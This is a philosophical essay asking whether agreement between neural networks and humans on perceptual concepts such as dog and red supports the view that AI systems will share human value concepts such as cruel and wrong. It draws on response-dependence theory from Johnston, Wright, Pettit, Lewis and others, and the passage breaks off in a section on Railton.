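# Response-dependent value concepts and what agreement between networks and humans on perceptual concepts can show about them

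## The inference from shared concepts to shared values, and the objection to it

A concept is response-dependent if whether it applies depends at least partly on how certain subjects would respond in certain conditions. Bitter is a common example, since on this view a food is bitter if it would taste a certain way to ordinary people in ordinary conditions. Some philosophers extend the account to value concepts such as wrong, cruel and beautiful. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, often group images and words much as people do, and some writers infer that AI systems will come to share human concepts in general, including value concepts. That inference is open to question if human reactions help determine what counts as cruel.

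Given a photograph of a man kicking a dog, we can ask whether it shows a dog and whether the act is cruel.

A network could learn most of what it needs to recognize dogs without anybody's opinion about them. Muzzles, paws and fur appear together in pictures far more often than they would by chance, so a network that has to predict the hidden part of an image does better if one of its internal states represents dogs. People only have to supply the word for a grouping that is already in the pictures.

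To answer the second question, the learner needs facts that the photograph leaves out, such as what the man intended and how much the kick hurt. A vet pinning down a terrier can look rougher than a man giving a dog a quick kick. But even these facts may not settle the question. Two people might agree that the man kicked the dog once, not hard, to teach it to stay off the road, and still disagree about whether he was cruel. If there is a right answer, and it depends partly on how people would react to the act, then the learner also needs a model of those reactions, which the pixels do not contain.

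Philosophers have older vocabulary for both halves of this contrast. Dog is the sort of concept they have in mind when they speak of natural kinds. A natural kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), is a grouping that follows the structure of nature and owes nothing to human interests; its members have properties in common, and what one learns about some of them carries over to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold, whose atomic structure marks it off from everything else, with "footwear under $100", which reflects somebody's budget. (Whether biological species are natural kinds is in fact disputed, so dog is a serviceable example and not a perfect one.)

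John Locke classed colours and tastes, such as red and bitter, as secondary qualities, which he took to be powers to produce certain experiences in perceivers. He distinguished them from primary qualities, such as shape, size and motion, which a body has whether or not anyone perceives it. Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls Locke's few pages on this distinction the most influential in the history of the subject, but warns that they are not necessarily accepted. Those who think value concepts are response-dependent usually model them on secondary qualities.

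Value concepts also differ in how much they describe. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, mainly evaluate, while thick concepts, such as cruel and brave, also describe. Someone who calls the kick cruel condemns it and also says, roughly, that the man made an animal suffer and either did not mind or enjoyed it.

### The convergence argument

The best-known evidence for shared concepts comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They hypothesize that neural networks with different training data and objectives, including image-only and text-only networks, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks agreed more about which images resemble which. Using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, they also found that the better a language model predicted text, the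 more closely its groupings of the captions matched vision models' groupings of the pictures.

They offer three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations will serve many tasks than will serve a few, so broad training narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. And deep networks lean towards simple solutions, which cuts down the remaining ways to differ. For one idealised kind of learner they can also say where the process ends. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* then approaches, up to a constant,

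log [ P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*) ],

which measures how much more often *a* turns up near *b* than chance would predict. If pictures and sentences both preserve everything about the underlying events, a learner of either kind ends with the same table of similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences do not preserve everything. Their counterexample is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is about a value and is hard to convey in a photograph. The agreement they measured between language and vision was also modest, 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or real difference. Later work has narrowed the finding further. Gröger and colleagues reanalysed the question in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports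 that, in their results, measures of overall similarity give the hypothesis limited support, while measures of which items are near neighbours do support it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes how to interpret even the neighbour result.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people want) had put forward a related idea in 2021, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims:

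- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that matters far away from it. To predict what a gearbox will do one needs the rotation angle of each gear and can ignore its atoms.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners, human or artificial, will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

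Put together, the two hypotheses yield an argument about value, which one can set out as follows.

1. Networks that differ in design and training come to group things in similar ways, and in ways that resemble human groupings.
2. They do so because the world has a structure that only a limited number of summaries capture well, and capable learners find those summaries.
3. Everyday human concepts are summaries of this sort.
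4. Human concepts of value are among those everyday concepts.
5. So capable networks will come to share human concepts of value.

Neither source draws the conclusion. Huh and colleagues say nothing about human values. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* says that the concepts it covers are the things humans care about, the "inputs to human values", which is a narrower claim than premise 4. Dog, kick and pain may all be inputs to a judgement of cruelty, but a learner could have all three concepts without the rule by which people get from them to that judgement. Wentworth did ask, in *Alignment By Default*, whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

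*an ontology of representations limits of universality* describes and rejects the hope that a model of the human world would contain an abstraction of human values simply by being accurate enough, so that engineers would only have to find it and use it. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange, the researcher known as davidad goes further. He holds that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability in practice involves learning basically all human concepts, and that the leading language models have picked up a natural abstraction of good along the way. The other participant, Gabriel Alfour, thinks that no human or machine has found such an abstraction.

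Some critics dispute premise 2 without disputing premise 4 in particular. Networks might agree because they are built alike and learn from the same human-made data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random weights resembled one another more than trained ones did, which suggests that a good part of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, compares the agreement to the similarity in body shape between sharks and dolphins, which is real but depends on the pressures that produced it. Its main example is an image classifier that agrees with people about photographs of apples but confidently reports a toaster when someone adds a faint pattern that people can barely see. The network's concept of an apple overlapped with the human one on ordinary pictures but differed from it elsewhere.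 The same could presumably happen with the concept of cruelty, whether or not that concept is response-dependent.

### The objection

The objection from response-dependence is to the inference from dogs and trees to value. It is consistent with premises 1 to 3 all being true of dogs and trees.

1. What a value concept covers, and where its boundaries lie, depends at least partly on human responses.
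2. The pressure behind convergence on perceptual concepts is structure in the world that does not depend on those responses.
3. Where a pressure does not depend on some factor, agreement produced by that pressure says little about concepts whose boundaries the factor helps to fix.
4. So agreement on perceptual concepts is poor evidence of agreement on concepts of value.

Let *P* be the finding that networks share human perceptual concepts, and *V* the hypothesis that they will share human concepts of value. *P* supports *V* to the extent that the ratio Pr(*P* | *V*) / Pr(*P* | not *V*) is greater than 1. The numerator is close to 1, because a system with the human concept of cruelty would almost certainly recognise dogs and kicks. According to the objection, the denominator is also close to 1, because the structure of images would have produced *P* whether or not *V* was true. The ratio is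 then only slightly above 1, so *P* is weak evidence for *V*. A failure to share perceptual concepts would have been more informative, because a network that could not form the concept of a dog would have been unlikely to form the concept of cruelty to dogs.

Several researchers who connect human-like concepts with human values claim no more than this. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) suggests that human-like representations might help with values "at the very least as pre-conditioning" for more targeted work.

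Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, report an experiment that separates the two ingredients. They collected people's ratings of short written descriptions of actions on morality and other values, such as honesty and fairness. They also collected judgements by people and language models of how similar the actions were. They then gave each simple learning agent one fixed set of similarity judgements. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose among ten actions drawn at random from fifty and received a reward centred on the human rating of its choice. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to the human ones learned the ratings faster and took fewer bad actions while learning.

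The formula behind their theoretical analysis shows why this helps and where the help stops. The agent's estimate for actions that nobody has rated for it is

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*,

where *K* holds the similarities among the rated actions, *K*\* the similarities between rated and new ones, and *y* the human ratings. The better *K* and *K*\* match the human pattern, the better the agent carries a rating over from one action to the next. But the evaluation enters only through *y*. Give two agents identical similarities and ratings of opposite sign, and their estimates will be opposite for every new action. Wynn and colleagues themselves call human-like representation "helpful (although not sufficient)". Their similarity judgements concerned descriptions of morally loaded actions, moreover, so agreement on dogs and trees would probably have bought the agents less.

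### A weak claim and a strong one

The objection is that convergence on perceptual concepts is poor evidence of convergence on value, which leaves open what other evidence would show. It is easy to confuse this with the stronger claim that AI systems will fail to learn human value concepts, which needs a further argument that no available data would be enough to learn them from.

That argument is hard to make about systems that learn from text. People write down what disgusts them and what they forgive, so a language model trains on an enormous record of the responses that, according to the objection, a learner needs. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that a model has to represent something of the norms behind an accusation or an excuse to predict how it will continue. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some direct evidence. It draws on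 moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few types, such as care and fairness, and found that language models come to separate these types internally during their initial training on text, in a pattern that matches human labelling. The distinction between care and fairness is coarse, and a model could draw it while placing the boundary of "cruel" somewhere different from most people. The finding still counts against the strong claim, but not against the weak one, because the models learned from records of human responses and not from the structure of images.

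A defender of the convergence argument could add that human reactions are events in the world like any others, so a complete enough model of reality would include them. That seems right, but it changes the argument. The agreement on value would then come from data about people, and the agreement on dogs would no longer support the inference.

Both claims are about having a concept, and neither implies that a system with the human concept of cruelty will avoid cruelty. The Cosmos Institute essay concedes this with the example of an actor who plays saints and villains equally well.

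### The trouble with red

The discussion so far has treated "perceptual" as if it meant "independent of human responses". This does little harm for concepts like dog and tree. Red, however, is clearly a perceptual concept, and on Locke's account redness is a secondary quality, a power to produce a certain experience in perceivers. Red things also don't form a natural kind, since a brick and a ripe tomato have little in common besides their colour.

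Networks nonetheless recover much of the human arrangement of colours. Huh and colleagues estimated the similarity between colours from the words that appear near colour words in text, and separately from which colours occur near each other in photographs. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people. One explanation is that human responses had already shaped the data, since people wrote the text and cameras record light in three channels chosen to suit human eyes. On that explanation, the networks learned a response-dependent pattern from data those responses had shaped, and the strong claim is that this will not happen with value. Another explanation is that human colour vision itself adapted to regularities in natural scenes, so learning from the scenes and learning from human responses would lead to similar arrangements.

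Either explanation makes the second premise of the objection too simple for colour. But the finding is limited, because the objection is about boundaries, and a map of distances can place orange nearer to red than to green without settling where red ends. If networks put the boundary of red where people put it, without using human labels, that would be better evidence about the concept "cruel" than any amount of agreement on the concept "dog".

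## Conceptual tests for whether a concept is response-dependent

The objection to the convergence argument assumes that human responses help determine what a value concept applies to. This is easy to accept for "nauseating", but whether it holds for "wrong" is hard to settle. Starting in the late 1980s, philosophers worked on tests to distinguish concepts that depend on our responses from those that only correlate with them.

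Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. He defined such concepts as showing a "conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses in certain specified conditions" (quoted in Yates, 2008, *Response-Dependence*). For example, nobody can explain what "nauseating" means without mentioning nausea, whereas one can explain what a square is by describing its sides and angles.

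Crispin Wright gave the dependence its standard form, the basic equation:

*x* is F if and only if subjects S would have response R to *x* in conditions C.

Here *x* is a thing, such as a tomato, a joke or an act, and F is the concept under test. S is the group of people whose responses count, which might be everybody, statistically normal people, or people of good character. R is their response, and C is the circumstances in which they must encounter *x*. For colour, Wright suggests unshadowed outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day, and an attentive observer with normal eyesight.

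Almost anything fits this schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a deliberately absurd example, in which an act is wrong if and only if it would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker just after waking up. So the interesting question is how to fill in the schema's letters.

The response, R, is the most problematic term. It could be a sensation (the tomato looks red), a feeling (the joke amuses people) or a judgement (people would call the act wrong). Wright prefers judgements, partly because he thinks that somebody without the concept of the funny could not be amused. David Lewis objected that if valuing a thing were just believing something about it, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude. Using judgements also makes the equation circular, since "good" appears on both sides of "*x* is good if and only if people would judge that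 *x* is good". Wright accepts the circle because he is not offering a definition. Johnston thought the problem went deeper. According to the lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), he argued that believing something is good cannot settle what counts as good unless "good" already has a meaning.

A learning system has some advantages here over a philosopher who wants a definition, because it can learn to predict when people will say "good" before it has the concept. But if the response R is a feeling, what people say is only indirect evidence of it.

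### Why a true equation is not enough

Take two instances of the equation:

- A thing is square if and only if it would look square to normal people in normal conditions.
- A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal people in normal conditions.

Both may well be true, but a tile looks square because it is square and human eyes are good at detecting shapes. With red, it is at least tempting to reverse the explanation and say that a tomato counts as red because of how it looks to us.

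Plato's *Euthyphro* illustrates the same point. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates thinks the gods love pious acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro is committed to the view that the gods' love makes them pious. Both accept the equivalence, so it cannot settle which of them is right. Wright draws the contrast by asking whether people's best judgements reflect a concept's existing extension (the set of things it covers) or determine what that extension is.

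The equation can also fail for a reason that has little to do with the concept. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its colour takes good light, but the chameleon turns green when somebody switches on the lamp. It was red in the dark, although nobody would have judged it red in good conditions. Ali Hossein Khani's encyclopedia article *Primary and Secondary Qualities: Wright's Account* describes Wright's repair, which moves the conditions to the front, so that *if* conditions C hold, then *x* is F if and only if S judge that *x* is F. The repaired equation covers only what people meet in good conditions, so a learner that relied on it would have trustworthy examples but no rule for extending them to the chameleon in the dark.

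### Wright's tests

Wright requires that anyone who has the concept could know the equation a priori, that is, by reflecting on the concept without making observations. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* explains why this might be a good test. If we could learn only from experience that things are F when people judge them F, we could imagine people's best judgements about what is F being wrong. We would then be imagining that something other than our responses determines which things are F.

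This test bears on why a learner might need human responses. If the equation is an empirical discovery, people's responses are one way among several to measure the property, and a learner with a ruler can do without them. If the equation is a priori, a system could sort every tomato correctly and still lack part of the concept, because it treated how tomatoes look to people as irrelevant.

However, an equation can be a priori for trivial reasons. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, imagines perfect squareness-detectors, hypothetical beings that perceive as square all and only the square things. We can know a priori that a thing is square if and only if these beings would perceive it as square, because that is how we defined them. Wright therefore adds that the conditions must be substantial, which means describing the subjects and circumstances without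 falling back on "whatever it takes to get it right". If we specify good light, a plain view and statistically normal people, the equation for square may still be true, but we can know it only from experience. Wright thinks the equation for red stays a priori under the same conditions.

Anyone who has written instructions for data labellers will recognise the requirement. Somebody could follow the instruction "Show people the object in daylight and ask those with normal colour vision", but "Ask the people who judge correctly" is useless unless one already knows which judgements are correct.

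Wright uses two further checks to address the remaining question, the order of determination, which divided Socrates and Euthyphro. The conditions must not presuppose facts about which things are F, and there must be no better explanation of the equation's a priori status than that people's judgements determine what is F. He needs the second check because of cases like pain. A person who has the relevant concepts is in pain if and only if they judge that they are, and we seem to know this a priori. But the likely reason is that people cannot be mistaken about their own pain, not that their judgement makes them be in pain.

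The order of determination matters when a network disagrees with people. Suppose a network classifies a floor tile as slightly oblong, but everyone who looks at it carefully in good light calls it square. The network may be right, and we can check with a tape measure. But if our responses determine a concept's extension, a network that disagrees with the right people in the right conditions is wrong, because there is no further fact for it to have detected.

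The table applies the tests to four concepts.

| Concept | Can one state substantial conditions that don't presuppose the answer? | Is the equation then a priori? | Which determines which? | Is the verdict in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Perhaps, if several people look from different sides at once | No, because measurement can overrule appearance | The shape determines how it looks | Hardly |
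| Red | Yes: daylight, normal eyesight, attention | Yes, according to Wright | How it looks determines the colour, according to Wright | Yes: Johnston denies that the equation is a priori, and Pettit that the property depends on responses |
| Disgusting | Yes, roughly: ordinary people who see, smell or taste the thing | Yes, on the usual view | The reaction determines what is disgusting | A little: one may hold that a thing must merit disgust and not just cause it |
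| Wrong | No, according to Wright, because the judge must be morally suitable | Only if one builds in the answer | Neither, according to Wright | Very much |

A square table can look like a rhombus from one corner, so a good judge of whether it is square has to walk round it. The table must keep its shape in the meantime, and requiring this presupposes facts about its shape. Wright avoids this difficulty by letting several observers look at once and pool their reports. But he still has to accept that whether a shape word applies depends on measurement as well as on looks. People found out that careful looking and careful measuring agree, and Wright calls this agreement a "deep fact of experience".

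For the moral case, Hossein Khani uses Wright's example of a culpably insensitive remark by Jones. A good judge of the remark must examine Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and attend to everything relevant. So far the conditions resemble those for red. But the judge must also be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments, since a callous person could meet all the other conditions and see nothing wrong with the remark. To decide who is suitable, we must already know something about what is insensitive or wrong. The conditions therefore presuppose moral facts, and they also come close to guaranteeing a correct verdict by stipulation.

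Wright, who devised the best-known tests for response-dependence, concluded that moral concepts fail them and that the comparison between moral qualities and colours is "misconceived". This is a problem for the objection to the convergence argument, but it gives the argument itself little support, because Wright did not conclude that wrongness is like shape. Evolution and the way objects affect our eyes can explain why human vision is good at shapes, and he saw "no inkling" of a similar explanation for moral value. The convergence argument needs one, because it relies on structure in the world to bring different learners to the same concepts.

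Wright's tests are also stricter than the objection requires. They test whether responses settle a concept's whole extension, but the objection requires only partial dependence. Philip Pettit's encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005) allows for concepts that satisfy the equation in only one direction. Perhaps nothing is cruel unless informed people would recoil from it, although they would also recoil from some things that are not cruel, such as surgery.

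Other philosophers have tried to rescue the equation for moral and other value concepts by describing the judges differently, either as people actually are or as idealised in non-moral terms, for instance as fully informed. Lewis, who idealised the judges, considered his own equation for value only "equivocally" analytic, meaning that it is true by definition on some ways of sharpening our ordinary concept but not on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists give up the a priori requirement and treat the equation as a necessary truth that has to be discovered, as people discovered that water is H₂O. On their view, a competent speaker might never suspect that wrongness depends on responses. Reflecting on the word "wrong" would be a poor way to find out, and asking a language model to analyse the word would presumably be no better.

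### The missing explanation argument

Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependent", came to doubt that it fits many everyday concepts. His missing explanation argument is about concepts of things we sense, such as red. Yates sets out the argument using a principle about substitution.

1. Suppose it is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
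2. Red is a quality that we sense. So some explanations of this form must be true: the tomato is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because it is red.
3. If two statements are equivalent a priori and of necessity, then putting one in place of the other cannot turn a true empirical explanation into one that we can know a priori to be false.
4. By step 1, we may replace "it is red" in the explanation. The result is that the tomato is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
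5. We know a priori that this is false as an explanation, since nothing explains itself.
6. So at least one of the assumptions is mistaken. Johnston keeps steps 2 and 3 and gives up step 1.

If the argument works, it shows only that our ordinary concept of red is not the concept of a disposition to look red. We could still discover that the *property* of being red is that disposition.

Alexander Miller objects to the substitution principle in step 3. He thinks it is plausible only if the two sides of the equation have the same content, which people who offer response-dependent equations need not claim. They may only want to point out a connection between two concepts. Yates is unpersuaded because, if the two sides differ in content and "red" appears on both, it is hard to see how anyone could know the equation a priori, which was the point of offering it.

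Peter Menzies and Pettit accept the substitution principle but find step 2 ambiguous. When we ask why the tomato is disposed to look red, we may want to know why it has that disposition, and the answer will be something about its skin. Or we may want to know why it looks red when somebody sees it, and then it is informative to say that it has a standing disposition to look red, just as we can explain why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile. Menzies and Pettit argue that the fact that we sense colours gives us only the second kind of explanation. Substitution then gives "the tomato looks red because it is disposed to look red", which may not be very illuminating but is not absurd.

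Johnston replied in 1998 that sensing a colour requires the stronger explanation, in which redness explains the disposition itself. Miller argues that the weaker explanation is enough. Yates questions even the weaker explanation, since a disposition may be too closely tied to its own exercise to count as a cause of it. In *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, Bradley (2011) accepts Johnston's criticism of the usual formulation but argues that a better formulation avoids it. Bradley compares the change to the move in the philosophy of mind from behaviourism, which equated mental states with dispositions to behave, to functionalism, which identifies them by their causal role.

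Johnston's argument rules out at most one account of what "red" means, and it does not apply to every concept, so some interesting concepts may still be response-dependent. According to *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge*, the argument probably does not apply to "nauseating", because "the fish nauseates people because it is nauseating" was never a causal explanation. The same seems true of "disgusting". Whether the argument applies to "wrong", as it does to "red", depends on whether wrongness ever causes people to condemn things. It does if people came to condemn the slave trade because it was wrong, and that "because" is causal.

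Step 2 contains most of what a learner should take from this dispute. If redness explains why tomatoes look red, then tomatoes have some property, apart from how they look, that explains it. A learner might be able to find that property by studying tomatoes.

### How people learn a concept and what it names

Pettit accepts this and builds a different theory of response-dependence around it. The theory relies on a distinction between concepts and properties. Someone can have the concept of water without having the concept of H₂O, although being water and being H₂O are the same property. Yates thinks most philosophers who write about response-dependent concepts are really making a claim about properties. Pettit is the exception, because he treats response-dependence as a feature of the concept and leaves open what kind of property the concept names.

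He starts from the way people learn a word like "red". Other people point to examples, and the child picks up the word because red things look alike to it. Speakers then find that they sometimes disagree, say when one of them sees a coat under a yellow street lamp. Because they want to talk about a feature that the coat has for everyone, they look for a reason to discount one of the appearances, and come to treat yellow light as misleading. Normal conditions are whatever conditions remain after speakers discount the misleading ones in this way. Speakers don't need to have the basic equation in mind to do this, since it is the theorist's description of their practice.

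On this account it is a priori that red things look red in normal conditions, but only because a property that did not produce those appearances would never have been called "red". The property itself may be physical. In *Response-Dependence Theories*, Pettit suggests a certain profile of surface spectral reflectances, meaning how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects. Such a profile can cause things to look red, which restores the explanation that Johnston said was missing. People's responses explain why the word refers to that property, but they are not part of the property.

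This weakens the step from "the concept is response-dependent" to "a learner must model human reactions". An instrument can measure a tomato's reflectance without any model of human vision, but that doesn't show that a learner could pick out red from reflectances alone. Many different reflectance profiles look red to people, and we group them together because of how human eyes respond to them. The learner therefore needs some information about human responses to find out which property the word names, though it may need none after that. How much it needs depends on the property. A few labelled examples might be enough for a property that stands out even without reference to human responses, as with dogs. When the instances have little in common except the responses they produce, the learner may need examples of every kind of instance, or else a model of those responses.

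Pettit's account also raises a difficulty for the objection to the convergence argument. He remarks that perhaps all the concepts we learn from examples rather than definitions are response-dependent in his sense. "Dog" would then be one of them, since children learn it by having dogs pointed out to them and noticing a likeness. If both "dog" and "cruel" are response-dependent in this sense, response-dependence can't explain why agreement about dogs should tell us little about cruelty. The objection also needs the claim that human responses do more to set the boundaries of "cruel" than of "dog". That is plausible, but Pettit's theory doesn't establish it.

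Vallentyne applies similar reasoning to wrongness. On one account, an act is wrong if people as they actually are now would disapprove of it in certain fixed conditions. Those people must be disapproving of some feature of the act, such as its failure to maximise happiness, which is Vallentyne's example. Because the account fixes both the people and the conditions, wrongness is identical to that feature. The reference to disapproval only picks out the feature, as "the clear stuff in our rivers" picks out H₂O, and the act would still have the feature if everyone's attitudes changed. If the feature is failure to maximise happiness, a learner could in principle detect wrongness by working out how acts affect happiness, without modelling disapproval.

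Vallentyne acknowledges that this assumes a broad sense of "attribute". People may disapprove of acts for many unrelated reasons, such as broken promises, pain or disrespect, and he counts the whole list, joined by "or", as a single attribute. That usage is legitimate, but it doesn't ensure that a learner would find the attribute on its own, because the items on the list may have nothing in common besides the disapproval. Pettit's theory has a similar gap, since he concedes, writing with Frank Jackson, that observers may fail to converge on any common property even in favourable conditions. Such a failure seems unlikely for colour, but it may seem more likely for insensitivity to people who have argued about whether a remark was insensitive.

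Some philosophers also resist treating the feature that people respond to as the property itself. *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* defends taking words such as "blameworthy" and "desirable" at face value, as names for a relation between things and blame or desire. It argues against identifying such properties with their grounds, the features that make things blameworthy or desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related line between rightness and whatever makes acts right. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can disagree about what makes acts right while both understand the word, which would be odd if the word meant one of the features they disagree about. On this view, a system that reliably detects intentional and unnecessary harm might agree with us in every case so far about which acts are blameworthy and still lack the concept. It would have no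 reason to group those acts with one that deserved blame on some other ground.

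## Whose responses count, and what a learner would have to model

If blame is what groups blameworthy acts together, the concept depends on whose blame counts, and philosophers disagree about that. The answer determines what a learner needs to know about people.

### Ordinary people as they are

The easiest people to observe are ordinary ones, with whatever knowledge and prejudices they happen to have. David Hume wrote that vice and virtue "may be compared to sounds, colours, heat and cold", which he called perceptions in the mind. Taken literally, this leaves no vice in the person or the act. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a passage in which he equates vice with a power to produce humility and hatred, and a power belongs to the thing that has it, as redness does on Locke's account. Hume's basic equation would then be roughly:

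A character trait is a vice if and only if it tends to make its owner ashamed and other people hostile.

Jesse Prinz, a contemporary philosopher who also bases morality on feeling, doubts that immoral acts have anything in common except that we frown on them. His list of examples runs from lying and hoarding to polluting and vandalising. One can put the view this way:

An act is wrong if and only if ordinary people, as they are, would be disposed to blame somebody for it.

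Prinz thinks blame involves different emotions depending on who did what, so that people who see a violation of the natural order feel disgust if somebody else committed it and shame if they did it themselves. A learner that equated wrongness with whatever makes people angry would therefore miss wrongs that elicit disgust or shame instead.

On this account the learner needs statistics about people's reactions, many of which are recorded in letters, court reports and online arguments. It also needs to model how reactions vary, because the average alone would not distinguish a policy that divides people from one that leaves everybody lukewarm. Vallentyne considers a form of affirmative action that some of the relevant people approve of and others condemn. If an act is wrong only when all of them disapprove, and permissible only when all of them approve, this policy is neither wrong nor permissible.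 He accepts such a middle category as long as it stays small.

A more serious problem is that actual reactions can rest on mistakes. Someone who looks through a window and sees a vet pinning down a terrier may be appalled until they learn that it is part of an operation. Most philosophers who favor the general approach therefore want to correct the reactions before counting them.

### People who have imagined it fully

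Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999) has the best-known correction. His equation is:

A thing of the right sort is a value if and only if, in ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value it.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains what Lewis means by these terms. To value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking in this sense. Ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person has vividly imagined what it would be like for the thing to be real. "We" are the people who share the relevant dispositions. If hardly anybody shares them, a speaker who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself.

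None of these terms presupposes which things are good, so Lewis avoids the difficulty that Wright found in describing a morally suitable judge. But each term makes the data harder to get. Sales figures show that people want cigarettes, but not whether they want to want them. To find that out, a learner has to look at what people write about their own desires, in diaries or letters to doctors.

The ideal conditions are harder still, because few people have met them for most things. Some have come close, and a few of those wrote about it. A learner could read monks' memoirs to find out how people value silence once they know it well. But people who join monasteries are more likely than others to enjoy silence, and the ones who enjoyed it may be likelier to write the memoir. The memoirs are evidence about

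Pr(values silence | chose a life of silence),

while Lewis's equation concerns how the rest of us would respond if we too had vividly imagined such a life. Statisticians call this a selection effect, and more memoirs of the same kind won't remove it. The learner would need a model of human psychology good enough to predict reactions that nobody has had yet.

Even a learner with such a model might not have the concept of wrongness, because Lewis's equation is about what is good. Lewis rejected the view that one should always do whatever produces the most good. Nolan guesses that Lewis would have condemned robbing friends and family to fund an effective charity, even if the charity did more good than the robbery did harm. The equation doesn't obviously explain that verdict. Nolan's reading of two letters Lewis wrote in 1991 suggests a possible explanation, which is that each person has values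 about their own conduct, such as not being a traitor, as well as values about how the world goes. A learner would then have to find out what people want to want to *be*, as well as what they want to want to happen.

Michael Smith (1989) idealises people differently. He holds that an act is right just in case the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by certain principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism, according to which an act that would relieve someone's pain is to that extent desirable. Smith thinks that all rational creatures who reasoned by such principles would have the desire. If he is right, his account offers more hope than any other response-dependent account that AI systems will share our values, since a sufficiently good reasoner might find the principles without studying humans. Agreement between networks and humans about dogs and trees would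 still be irrelevant, because the system would find the principles by reasoning. Smith concedes that there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, all judgements that an act is right are strictly false, unless we revise what we mean by "right".

### If everyone came to approve of cruelty

Correcting people's factual mistakes doesn't help if people themselves change. In Yates's colour example, surgeons alter everybody's eyes overnight, so that whatever gave people red sensations yesterday gives them green ones today, and vice versa. If a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to give normal people red sensations, grass is now red and British post boxes are green, although neither has physically changed. Many philosophers would say instead that the grass is still green but now looks red. Yates doesn't object to saying that the grass turned red, but is less sure about accepting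 the parallel result for morality.

Simon Blackburn's case is the parallel. Suppose everybody comes to approve of cruelty to animals, and take the equation

An act is wrong if and only if normal people would disapprove of it in normal conditions.

If an act is wrong just when normal people disapprove of it, then kicking a dog for fun would stop being wrong once they came to approve of it. Blackburn thinks their approval would not make it permissible: "it just means that everyone has deteriorated". Giving these people more information wouldn't help, since they may already know exactly how much the dog suffers. One could stipulate that the judges be kind, but then the account would rely on a moral standard it was supposed to explain.

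The usual repair is rigidification, which ties the concept to the responses that people actually have now:

An act is wrong if and only if people as they actually are now would disapprove of it in conditions as they actually are now.

The word "actually" ties the judgment to the dispositions people have now. To decide whether a kick in the year 2300 would be wrong, we ask how people with our present dispositions would react to it, and they would disapprove. The approval of people in 2300 is irrelevant, and we can call them callous. Vallentyne says the same about people who come to approve of torture for fun because something in the atmosphere has altered their characters.

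This gives the verdict that most of us want, but it also makes our descendants' opposite verdict true. The people of 2300 tie the word "wrong" to their own actual responses, so they say something true when they call the kick permissible. Vallentyne compares the word, on this version of the account, to "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Two sides who seem to disagree about cruelty would be talking about different properties. One could avoid this by letting a single occasion, such as the first use of the word, fix its reference for everyone later. But it is hard to see why the reactions of the first people to say "wrong" would be worth preserving.

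Lewis was uneasy about the same thing. He wrote that his theory does "not quite" imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, "but it comes too close for comfort."

The designer of a learning system must choose whether to define cruelty by people's current responses or by responses recorded at a fixed time. A system that kept updating its concept to match current opinion could make a cruel act count as acceptable by persuading people to accept it. Using a fixed record prevents this, but it also preserves whatever people today are wrong about. Thompson's *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2006) treats it as part of our notion of morality that slavery was immoral even when many people thought it permissible. If responses recorded at that time had been made the permanent standard, there would have been no reason to correct them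 later.

### Bitter for some people and not for others

Peter Railton doubts that value concepts are rigid. In *Red, Bitter, Good* (1998), he asks how well the analogy between colour and value holds and, according to Yates, concludes that "good" behaves more like "bitter" than like "red".

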